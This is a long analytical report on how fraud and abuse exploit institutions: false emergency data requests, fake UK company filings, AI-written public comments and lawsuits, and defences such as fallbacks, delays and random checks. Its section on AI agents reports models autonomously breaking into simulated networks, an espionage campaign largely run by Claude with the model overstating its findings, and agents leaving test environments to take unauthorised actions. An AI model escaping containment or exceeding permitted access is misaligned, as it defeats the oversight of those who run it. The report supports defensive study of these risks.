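Police sometimes need information from a technology company faster than a court can act, for instance to find a kidnapped child. American law lets a company release a user's data without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Criminals have abused this exception by sending false requests from hacked police and government email accounts, as the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned.

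A single successful false request can expose someone's personal details, and the company can't take the information back. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the FBI had seen more posts on criminal forums about such requests and about the sale of stolen official email credentials. The posts are evidence of a market, but they can't be used to estimate how often the method works because they don't show how many false requests companies received or granted.

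A false request sent from a real police email account resembles the fraudulent orders that thieves sent through Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT connection. A company can check such a request by calling the police force on a number it already holds. This usually takes minutes, but if nobody answers at night, the company must risk either helping a criminal or failing a victim. Police forces could make this less common by staffing a contact line at all hours.

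### False companies on the British register

For most of its history, Companies House, which keeps the United Kingdom's company register, recorded what people told it, a role its *Then and now* (2025) describes as "passive record-keeping". False entries could stay on the register for long periods, and removing one often required an outside complaint or a slow legal process.

In 2024 Companies House investigated hundreds of new companies that had copied the identities of well-known restaurant groups. According to Companies House's *Our new powers in action* (2025), people who do this usually want to open bank accounts, place large orders or attract investment under a false identity. The agency removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments of people to run or control them, exactly three per company, so whoever was responsible probably completed the form the same way each time.

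Those figures measure the volume of false filings and the work of removing them, but not the resulting losses. Fraudsters get their money from suppliers and banks that trust an entry in the register, so losses from a false registration fall on people who never dealt with Companies House.

### AI-written comments and objections

More recent reports describe a rise in comments written wholly or partly by AI, but few give numbers. The best-known figure from 2026 was journalists' report of 500,000 comments on proposed changes to American rules for federal grants. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) puts the true count at a little over 164,000. Regulations.gov had included unchecked numbers supplied by filers in its totals. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on another proposal, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The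 General Services Administration, which runs the site, fixed the flaw on 4 September.

Some of the excess may have been honest, because the figure was meant to include people who joined in a group comment. Even 164,000 is a lot, since federal rules rarely draw 100,000 comments. But neither total shows how many comments AI wrote or how many used invented identities.

Journalists most often cite a case from Southern California as proof of influence. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items before it attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for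 advocacy campaigns.

The evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. The agency contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and only five replied. Two had sent their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were typical, which is uncertain, the share of false messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so about 4% of them would have had to respond to account for the emails, which is possible.

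Whether the emails changed the result is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and the consultant who ran the campaign said they helped in "turning the tide", though he said so in a sponsored article about his own success. Planning Magazine credits the emails with swaying the decision. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members cited the cost to owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electricity grid. The rules would have passed if two members had voted the other way, but nobody has shown that the emails changed two votes.

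A smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area may have had as much effect. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters that seemed to come from worried residents, and that a business group paid for the service. Regulators noticed the apparent local opposition, and their staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. As in Southern California, the order of events doesn't prove that the letters caused the recommendation. If they did, 85 letters had more effect than millions of comments at the FCC, probably because a local office has less other evidence of what residents think.

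Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) mentions officials "inundated with seemingly fake public feedback". The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* says English councils report receiving more AI-written objections to building plans, some of which cite policies or court cases that don't exist. A developer quoted in RICS Land Journal, a surveyors' magazine, says one scheme can now attract thousands of long objections built on similar templates. But developers have an interest in dismissing objections, and a resident who uses AI to describe a real worry about traffic is not abusing the process.

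### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts offer much better data, because they record every case and whether each side has a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It wrongly flagged only one of the 800 from before AI tools were widely available.

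| Measure | Before widespread AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Number of these cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Documents and other entries per self-represented case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Sampled complaints containing AI-written text | Almost none | 18% (early 2026) |

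Entries from self-represented cases rose by 158% per court because the number of cases rose by about 87% and entries per case rose by 38% (1.87 × 1.38 = 2.58). Courts are not closing the cases any faster, and they can't turn them all away. Congress would have to create new judgeships to add permanent capacity.

Everyone got access to the same AI tools at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. Still, the timing and pattern fit that explanation. The share had been stable for about 20 years, and filings in all but six states now exceed their pre-AI peak. The increase is concentrated in simpler kinds of case, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and is almost absent from complex ones such as patent disputes.

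More filings haven't brought more success. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI drafting in civil rights cases and some other statutory cases. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The study can't distinguish whether AI encourages people to bring weak claims or people with weak claims are more likely to use it. Self-represented plaintiffs did badly long before AI, losing 96% of their cases between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

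These lawsuits mostly take up court time, but that doesn't make them abuse. First-time filers were more common among the flagged complaints than among the others, which doesn't fit the idea that a few serial litigants are behind the increase. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a father who speaks English as a second language and drafted a lawsuit with his son and AI, which he called "a game changer". A rule that kept out AI-written complaints would also keep out people like him, some of whom have good cases.

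### Checking people before paying or registering

When an agency can recover only a few per cent of stolen money, it has good reason to check claims before it pays. But even an accurate check stops many honest people. Suppose 130 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It stops 117 fraudulent claims and about 44 honest ones, so 27% of the claims it stops are honest. If fraud later falls to 20 claims per 1,000, the same check stops 18 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so 73% of the claims it stops are honest.

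At the end of 2020, California froze payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims that it suspected of fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, later reported that more than half were legitimate. The freeze presumably also stopped a lot of fraud, but some of the unconfirmed claims may have belonged to honest people who gave up.

Michigan had worse results when a state computer system accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Officials later re-examined about 22,000 findings that the system had made without human involvement, and reversed 93% of them. These wrongful accusations did more damage than a delay would have, because the state also demanded repayment and penalties. When a result looks suspicious, the agency should ask for more evidence and have a person review it before accusing anyone.

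Agencies can also reduce the harm delays cause. They could make a small first payment while they finish checking a claim, set themselves a deadline for each check, and let people without a smartphone or the usual documents prove their identity in person. A thief could still take the first payment, but that is much less than months of benefits.

Identity checks are easier to justify for company directors, because a delay of a few days usually harms them less than it harms someone who has just lost a job. Britain introduced mandatory checks in November 2025, and nearly 4 million people have verified their identities, according to the UK government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*. Before that, Companies House had used new powers to reject more than 10,200 suspicious applications in a year and correct false information affecting 100,400 companies. These counts measure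 activity, so to judge whether the reforms reduce fraud, Companies House would also need to count the false entries it missed and the honest applications it refused or delayed.

An identity check does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* reports that Companies House had removed 145,000 registered office addresses suspected of being used without consent, while referrals to the Insolvency Service, which can shut down illegal businesses, had led to 19 investigations. One person may be responsible for hundreds of false addresses, so the gap between abuse and enforcement is smaller than it looks, but still very wide.

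### Limiting bulk filings and confirming authors

Britain also plans to restrict who may file. CMS, a law firm, says that from around the end of 2026 a company's filings will have to come from a verified officer or employee, or from an authorised and supervised provider. This would make bulk abuse easier to trace, but more filings would depend on the providers' honesty. After one recent operation, the National Crime Agency announced that three high-risk providers would close and another 27 faced enforcement action.

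A similar limit on comments would do more harm, because unions and charities legitimately collect thousands of letters from their members, and a cap per sender would shut them out along with the impostors. An agency could instead group similar letters, read their shared argument once and record how many authors had confirmed their names.

The agency should ask for that confirmation when people submit their comments. In Southern California, staff asked months too late and heard from 3% of the people they contacted. Someone who has just written a comment is likely to answer a confirmation message, and someone whose name was borrowed can report it. The secure online portal that the air district is considering could do this. People without email would need another way to comment. The agency should also be able to confirm a name without publishing it, so that employees can safely criticise their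 own industry.

### Judging comments by content

Mass comments lose much of their power if officials judge only the arguments. Federal agencies already follow a rule like this, but elected officials do not have to. RICS Land Journal reports that the number of objections carries political weight with councillors even when the objections have little substance. That is partly reasonable, because councillors are supposed to care what residents want. They would learn more from a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents, which would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, and nobody could change the result by sending more letters. Because surveys cost money, a council might reserve them for its most disputed decisions.

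Reading for content takes time, and AI can reword one argument so many ways that grouping letters by their text becomes less reliable. AI can also speed up the reading. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a blog post from the British housing ministry, reports that in an English trial a tool called PlanAI summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, a job that took staff 18.5 hours. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) explains that councils in later pilots still needed planning officers to check the results. A summary can also repeat an invented court case as if it were real.

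American agencies have a legal reason to keep people involved in rulemaking. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). For example, an AI tool might leave out a serious objection, which the agency would then fail to answer.

Disclosure can help reviewers decide what to check. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires people who intentionally use AI to prepare evidence for an English planning case to declare it. Honest users will mostly comply but an impostor won't, so a missing declaration isn't evidence that a document is genuine.

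Careful human review worked in a dispute over Heaven, a well-known London nightclub. When Westminster City Council reviewed the club's licence, it received many AI-generated messages and a petition claiming that the club was a blight on the area. Accepting them could have led to severe restrictions or closure. 11KBW's *Heaven nightclub* reports that the licensing committee disregarded the messages after hearing evidence on whether the supposed senders existed and whether their claims were true. A local businessman later pleaded guilty to making a false statement by generating two of the emails. The barrister Philip Kolvin writes that this was the first conviction for the offence.

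A committee can investigate like this for one nightclub, but nobody could do it for 22 million comments. A large agency would have to save such scrutiny for filings that might change its decision, such as those that introduce new evidence. A real resident can write an odd letter, so if the agency doubts someone's evidence, it should give them a chance to respond before disregarding it.

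## Tests and observed conduct of AI agents

In most of the comment campaigns that officials have investigated, nobody could be sure which messages a machine had written. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers produce the messages themselves. Two experiments tested how American institutions responded to AI-written text, though both used models far weaker than today's.

### Letters and comments from early models

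In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by a language model. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, produced new letters based on them. The researchers sent about 7,200 legislators a random mix of student and GPT-3 letters, 32,398 emails in all, and counted the replies.

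Legislators replied to the AI-written letters about two percentage points less often than to the human-written ones. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, but the rate for AI letters was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. With roughly 16,000 emails of each kind, chance would seldom produce an overall gap of more than about one point, so some offices probably noticed a difference. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that one letter introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, and that an office wrote back to ask whether the name was right.

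A reply suggests the office thought the sender was probably real, though some offices may send everyone the same acknowledgement. A reply also doesn't show that the letter changed a vote. Susan Lerner of the campaign group Common Cause New York told Gothamist that email was a limited test because legislators spend more time reaching people through channels such as social media.

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test that Weiss ran in October 2019 on a federal comment site. The site was collecting comments on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Over about four days it accepted all 1,001 comments that Weiss's program submitted, which made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. Weiss estimated the cost at under $100, or less than ten cents per comment, compared with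 about 50 cents in the industry campaign against net neutrality. A language model wrote the comments, but Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept only the more coherent half, so the result reflects a person and a model working together.

Weiss also asked 108 people to tell a sample of these comments from others on the site. All of them had first passed a short test with more obvious examples. They were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance. They judged most comments to be human, both the machine's (69%) and the others (67%).

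These readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and saw only its text. An agency can examine more than the text. Planning Magazine reports that staff in Southern California identified suspicious emails about gas heaters by using technical data about the emails as well as patterns in their language.

Both experiments burdened people who hadn't agreed to take part. Weiss put an identifying code in every comment, told the agency on the first working day after the comment period closed, and withdrew all the comments. But for up to nine days, the public record contained invented testimony from supposed doctors and social workers.

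Kreps and Kriner's experiment took time from legislators' staff that could not be returned. If each email took two minutes, the total was about 1,080 hours nationwide, or nine minutes per legislator. The Inter-Mountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023), a West Virginia newspaper column, treats a legislator and the state's few legislative staff as victims of the study. It also wrongly says that AI generated all the letters. Asking for consent just before the emails arrived would have spoiled the test, because staff would have looked for fakes. Researchers could instead recruit offices that agree to receive some test letters at an unannounced time within the next year.

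Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a current model. The closest recent work, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), examines the content of AI-written comments. It collected 42.3 million comments on American federal rules, asked several models how they would change proposed rules, and compared their answers with what people had written. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models criticised proposals in general terms and offered fewer citations and less personal experience than people did.

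A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model might raise a good point that nobody else noticed. But specific comments seem to have some influence. When agencies modified part of a proposed rule, they took wording directly from 11% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to it, and when they added a new part, from 26%. These percentages exclude provisions that agencies left unchanged, and an agency might have chosen the same words anyway. Still, someone who wants to change a rule would probably gain more from one well-researched comment than from a thousand vague ones.

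### How long a task models can complete

Writing a letter or comment is a single step, but for longer work METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses the 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to models.

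In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

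The 27 hours is how long a person would need, and a model may finish much sooner. It also fails half the time. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every hour's worth of work. A model with a 27-hour horizon then completes a task of *t* hours with probability

0.5^(*t*/27).

This gives a 95% chance of success on a two-hour task but only about 2% on a 160-hour working month. But if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in about nine months, so a defence that relies on today's limit may not last long.

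Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group, has found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers during training. In METR's tests, models did worse on tasks that needed more judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Weak judgement would handicap a planner that needed to understand why its first plan had failed.

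AI probably adds most to the danger in systems that were already highly predictable, because work there is easier to check than work that depends on judgement. A planner soon knows whether a payment order passed or a software package installed, and models have improved fastest with this kind of feedback. But a planner may wait months to learn whether an official was persuaded, and may never find out which argument worked.

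### Twelve successes on a simulated network

Computer networks also give quick feedback. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them without human help. In April 2026 it reported that a model from the American company Anthropic was the first to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

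The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run.

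Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The public versions might therefore refuse the same work.

Even 12 successes out of 12 leave some doubt about the true success rate. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row, so any rate above that is plausible. These rates apply only to Zero Energy, and repeated success there is little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

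### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. If an intrusion took 200 actions that each left some trace, and a security team had a 1% chance of noticing each one and stopping the intruder, only 13% of intrusions would succeed (0.99²⁰⁰). At 0.1% per action, 82% would succeed. The test can't show which chance is more realistic, and companies surely differ, since some have people watching day and night and others have nobody.

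A failed action in a simulation also has no lasting consequences. In a real network, it might leave evidence for the police or alert the victim, who could shut the intruder out and warn other companies. A planner trying to avoid this would have to work more slowly and pass up some opportunities. Success in a network where nobody is watching doesn't show how well a model can make those choices.

On the other hand, many real networks are probably easier to enter than Zero Energy. They contain forgotten computers and old software, and the only person responsible for security may have other duties. For such an organisation, the earlier test on a weakly defended network may be the better guide.

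### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

There is much less evidence from real networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

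The group got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic didn't publish an exact figure, but if it was between three and five, the success rate was about 10–17%. This is far below the rate on Zero Energy, but the two aren't directly comparable because the campaign took place more than a year earlier, used weaker models, and targeted real organisations with different defences. The report is still more useful than most accounts of intrusions because it gives the approximate number of attempts.

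Claude also slowed the group down by overstating what it had found. It sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its claims. If AI does 80–90% of the labour, the same staff can pursue five to ten times as many targets. If checking takes up another tenth of the original labour, they can pursue between three and five times as many.

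These estimates depend on Anthropic's own account. The company could see how the group used Claude, but it saw less of what happened inside each victim's network. Some outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check its claims. Anthropic may benefit from an account that makes its model look powerful, although the episode was also embarrassing for the company.

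Agents have also done harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments and entered other systems, and the European Commission reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. In similar incidents, agents took 19 unauthorised actions during the AI Security Institute's own tests, according to Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). The institute paused its highest-risk tests, then resumed most work after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

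### Speed and scale compared with long-range planning

So far, the evidence is strongest that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper. An intrusion that takes five hours can start after the staff go home and finish before they return. People can be slow to respond even at work, as the thefts from BMP Money Plus and Bangladesh Bank showed.

Lower costs also change which organisations are worth attacking. An attempt that costs $50 could be worthwhile against a small firm that no expert team would spend a week on. Small firms that were safe mainly because nobody bothered to attack them are the most exposed to this change.

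Long-range planning requires other abilities. The person or group behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the xz project's maintainer. The work may have taken only a few hundred hours, perhaps ten or twenty times the longest time horizon METR has measured. But it also required judging what an overworked volunteer would respond to and knowing when to wait. The simulated network and METR's software tasks don't measure these skills, which would not make a chaotic system predictable in any case.

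A planner that predicts poorly can partly compensate by making many short attempts against similar targets, and with AI each extra attempt takes fewer resources. This makes it more valuable for a bank to warn other banks when it notices an attempt.

AI can also make people more dangerous without planning better than they do. In the espionage campaign, people supplied the strategy and Claude did most of the work. None of these studies compares such a team with an equally skilled team without AI on the same real targets, so we don't know how much more often the team with AI would succeed.

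### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have some advantages over attackers. A company can test its own network as often as it likes without fear of being caught, and can give a model its private source code. If a thorough test costs $50 in computing, even a small firm could afford one after every major change. It would still need access to a capable model that will run such tests, and someone who understands the results.

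AI has already found and repaired flaws in widely used software. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a competition for automated systems. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that the organisers hadn't planted. That year, Anthropic's staff also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the espionage campaign.

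A software flaw remains dangerous until people install the fix. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. Its advice includes connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

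Installing fixes within hours conflicts with CISA's seven-day wait for new packages, unless somebody approves urgent fixes early. Connecting fewer systems to the internet avoids this conflict and gives some protection against undiscovered flaws, though staff may lose convenient remote access.

Operators of essential services often can't install fixes that quickly. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on AI in services such as energy, water and health care, and found that much of it assumes engineers can test a tool offline and see how its model works. But many operators run old equipment around the clock, have little time for testing and depend on models that only the supplier can inspect. Thapa and colleagues recommend giving AI tools narrow permissions, requiring a person's approval for important actions and making those actions easy to reverse. These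 precautions are sensible, but the review doesn't measure how many failures they would prevent.

AI defences could also create new chokepoints. Thapa and colleagues warn that when many operators rely on the same model or data source, one compromise can expose all of them. CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted many operators at once through an ordinary security program. An AI tool with permission to change settings on its own could do more damage, and operators might take longer to work out what it had changed.

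Government agencies that use AI to handle large numbers of comments could overlook some groups' arguments without noticing. At least seven American federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. In their tests, most models agreed most with commenters from government and industry, and least with labour unions. An agency that asked such a model to predict objections to a rule might miss the ones that unions would make. The tests had models write feedback rather than summarise comments, so summaries may not have the same bias. Agencies could check by having staff read a random sample of the comments and look for arguments the AI summary left out.

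## Evidence on defences that apply to every system

An organisation that relies on a shared AI tool, a service provider, a certificate authority or a single claims computer needs a way to keep working if it fails or falls under someone else's control. Four defences could help in all these cases: manual fallbacks that staff have practised, replaceable suppliers, limits and delays on actions with serious consequences, and unpredictable checks.

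Nobody seems to have tested any of these defences in a randomised trial. The next best evidence is a comparison between organisations that the same event affected differently, and such comparisons exist only for fallbacks and replaceable suppliers.

| Defence | Best evidence of effect | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fallback | Manual payments and longer hours roughly halved the disruption from the attack on an American bank service provider | Whether it would work for the largest banks |
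| Replaceable suppliers | Customers of NotPetya's victims lost more when they had fewer alternatives | Whether paying for a second supplier in advance is worth the cost |
| Limits and delays | Reports of individual thefts in which a hold saved money | How many thefts they prevent overall |
| Unpredictable checks | Patrol schedules lost their patterns and covered valuable sites more often | Whether attacks became less likely |

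### Practising the manual fallback

A fallback can be much slower than the normal system and still be useful. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and its computers fail for five days. Without a fallback, 5,000 cases are waiting when the computers return. If staff process 300 a day by hand during the failure, 3,500 are waiting. If the office then handles 1,200 cases a day, it clears the backlog at 200 a day, which takes 17.5 days instead of 25.

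Hiring enough temporary staff to handle 1,400 cases a day after the restart would clear even the full backlog of 5,000 in 12.5 days. In this example, extra capacity after the failure shortens the recovery more than manual work during it, although manual work lets staff deal with the most urgent cases immediately.

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that organisations have to test their fallbacks deliberately. Many hospitals use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal results. If clinicians lose the ability to do this themselves, an outage will slow care when delays are most dangerous to patients. The argument is plausible, but measurements are needed to show how fast such skills fade.

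A year of successful monthly drills is only 12 successes, the same number GPT-6.2 Astra had on Zero Energy, so the manual fallback could still fail about a fifth of the time. Drills on quiet afternoons are also weak evidence of how the fallback would work on a busy morning, but a drill on a busy morning could hurt someone. A hospital could compromise by testing one ward at a time and keeping the normal system ready to take over. The fallback also needs identity checks as strict as the normal system's.

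### Keeping a second supplier

If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But suppose a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from something they share, such as a cloud host. Both are then down about 0.11% of the time, or more than nine hours a year. The second supplier still cuts downtime about ninefold, but the shared host causes nearly all of what remains. Moving one supplier to a different host would therefore help more than adding a third supplier on the shared host.

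The alternative suppliers also need spare capacity. If the supplier that fails has 60% of an industry's customers, the others have to handle 2.5 times their normal work.

Diversity makes an organisation harder to run, because staff have to learn two systems, install two sets of updates and keep the switch between them working. A second supplier can also increase the risk of data theft. If each supplier has a 1% chance per year of leaking a customer's data and both hold a copy, the chance of a leak is about 2%. The risk of false instructions also rises if either supplier can send instructions on its own, much as any one of hundreds of certificate authorities can vouch for a website. A customer can reduce these risks by giving the second supplier only encrypted data and allowing it to send instructions only in an emergency.

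### Limits, delays and the people who wait

A rate limit caps a theft at the permitted rate multiplied by the time defenders take to react. If an account can send at most $100,000 an hour and the bank takes six hours to notice a theft and block the account, the thief gets no more than $600,000. A bank that reacts more slowly at night could set a lower limit for those hours.

A delay helps only if somebody objects before it ends. If objections arrive at random after *m* hours on average, a delay of *D* hours stops this share of false instructions:

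1 − exp(−*D*/*m*)

With an average of 12 hours, a four-hour delay stops 28% of them and a 24-hour delay stops 86%.

Delays mostly affect honest users. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, ten of them fraudulent. Delaying every payment by 24 hours would stop eight or nine of the fraudulent ones and hold up almost a million honest ones. If the bank instead delayed only unusual payments, using a rule that flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of honest ones, it would stop about seven fraudulent payments and hold up about 5,000 honest ones. This is a far better trade-off, though it would get worse as thieves learned to make their payments look ordinary.

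Some of those 5,000 payments will be urgent, such as a deposit due that day. As with urgent software fixes, the bank needs someone who can release them early. Requiring two people to approve large releases would make deception harder.

### How often to check at random

Checks cost time too, so an agency usually wants to inspect only some cases. Suppose that misuse gains a person 1 if nobody checks and costs them 4 if somebody does. If the agency checks a share *p* of cases at random, the person's expected gain is

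(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 20%, so checking more than 20% of cases makes misuse unprofitable. In general, for a gain *g* and a penalty *c*, the agency has to check more than *g*/(*g* + *c*) of cases. If a check detects misuse only 80% of the time, the agency has to check more than 25% of cases.

Checking every fifth case takes as much work as checking a random fifth of them, but it may deter nobody, because a planner who works out the pattern will avoid the cases that will be checked. The agency should also draw the cases after people have filed them, so that nobody can find out in advance that theirs will be checked and withdraw it.

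The calculation depends on the penalty. Someone indifferent to it has *c* = 0, and no checking rate below 100% makes misuse unprofitable for them. This could be a person abroad whom the police can't reach, or a state agency that treats failed attempts as routine.

Someone who can discard an identity is nearly as hard to deter. If the penalty falls only on a shell company that costs 0.05 to replace, the agency would have to check more than 95% of cases (1/1.05) to deter them. If it checks 20%, they need an average of 1.25 attempts to get one past the checks. Making identities more expensive to replace, for example by verifying the people behind a company, also makes random checks more effective.

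Large gains cause a similar problem. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is still 4, the rate has to exceed 96%. An agency should therefore check nearly all of its largest payments and sample the small ones.

Random checks still help against people they don't deter, if staff check before the action takes effect. Checking 20% of actions blocks a fifth of single attempts. If a plan needs ten actions in a row and one discovery ends it, the planner succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

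### Randomised patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system called ARMOR since August 2007 to choose where to put road checkpoints and send dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* explains that the police can't cover everything at once, so an attacker who watches regular patrols can plan around them. Purely random patrols would waste effort on unimportant places, so ARMOR randomizes its choices but gives some more weight than others.

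It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. Suppose an attack on terminal A is worth 4 to the attacker and an attack on terminal B is worth 1, and a patrol reduces either to zero. If one patrol splits its time evenly between the terminals, the attacker chooses A and expects to gain 2. If the patrol spends 80% of its time at A, the expected gain is 0.8 at either terminal (0.2 × 4 or 0.8 × 1). That is the lowest expected gain the police can achieve with one patrol, even if the attacker knows the percentages, as long as the attacker doesn't know where the patrol will be on a given day.

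The United States Coast Guard adopted a related system, PROTECT, for its patrols in the port of Boston. *PROTECT* explains that the system does not assume a perfectly rational attacker, so its schedule allows for attackers who make mistakes. The system uses a quantal response model, in which the chance of choosing a target is proportional to exp(*λU*), where *U* is the target's value to the attacker and *λ* measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. When *λ* is zero, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as *λ* grows, the attacker's choices approach perfect rationality.

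An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), who include Coast Guard staff, report that the Coast Guard considered the Boston deployment of PROTECT a success. The Coast Guard reports that PROTECT eliminated the patterns in earlier schedules and increased patrols to the port's most valuable sites. It then tested the system in New York, and *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013) mentions possible nationwide use.

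These results show that patrols became harder to predict and went where the Coast Guard wanted them, but not that attacks became less likely, which would be very hard to measure. A port that faced an average of one attempt every 20 years would have a 78% chance of seeing none in any five years, even if its patrols deterred nobody.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues faced the same problem when they evaluated ARMOR. They point out that computer scientists' usual tests, such as speed and proofs that a solution is the best possible, may be largely irrelevant to whether a security system works. A schedule proven best for the game its designers described could still be poor if they misjudged which terminal an attacker would prefer.

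Payment systems and benefit offices could learn much more from random checks, because they handle thousands of cases a day and see fraud regularly. If an agency checks 1,000 claims at random and finds 20 false ones, it can estimate that about 2% of all claims are false, give or take 0.9 percentage points, which it can't do from case reports. The agency could also check 5% of claims in some randomly chosen offices and 25% in others to see whether more checking reduces false claims. Random checks would still miss any fraud that passes them.

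### Why identical AI monitors miss the same things

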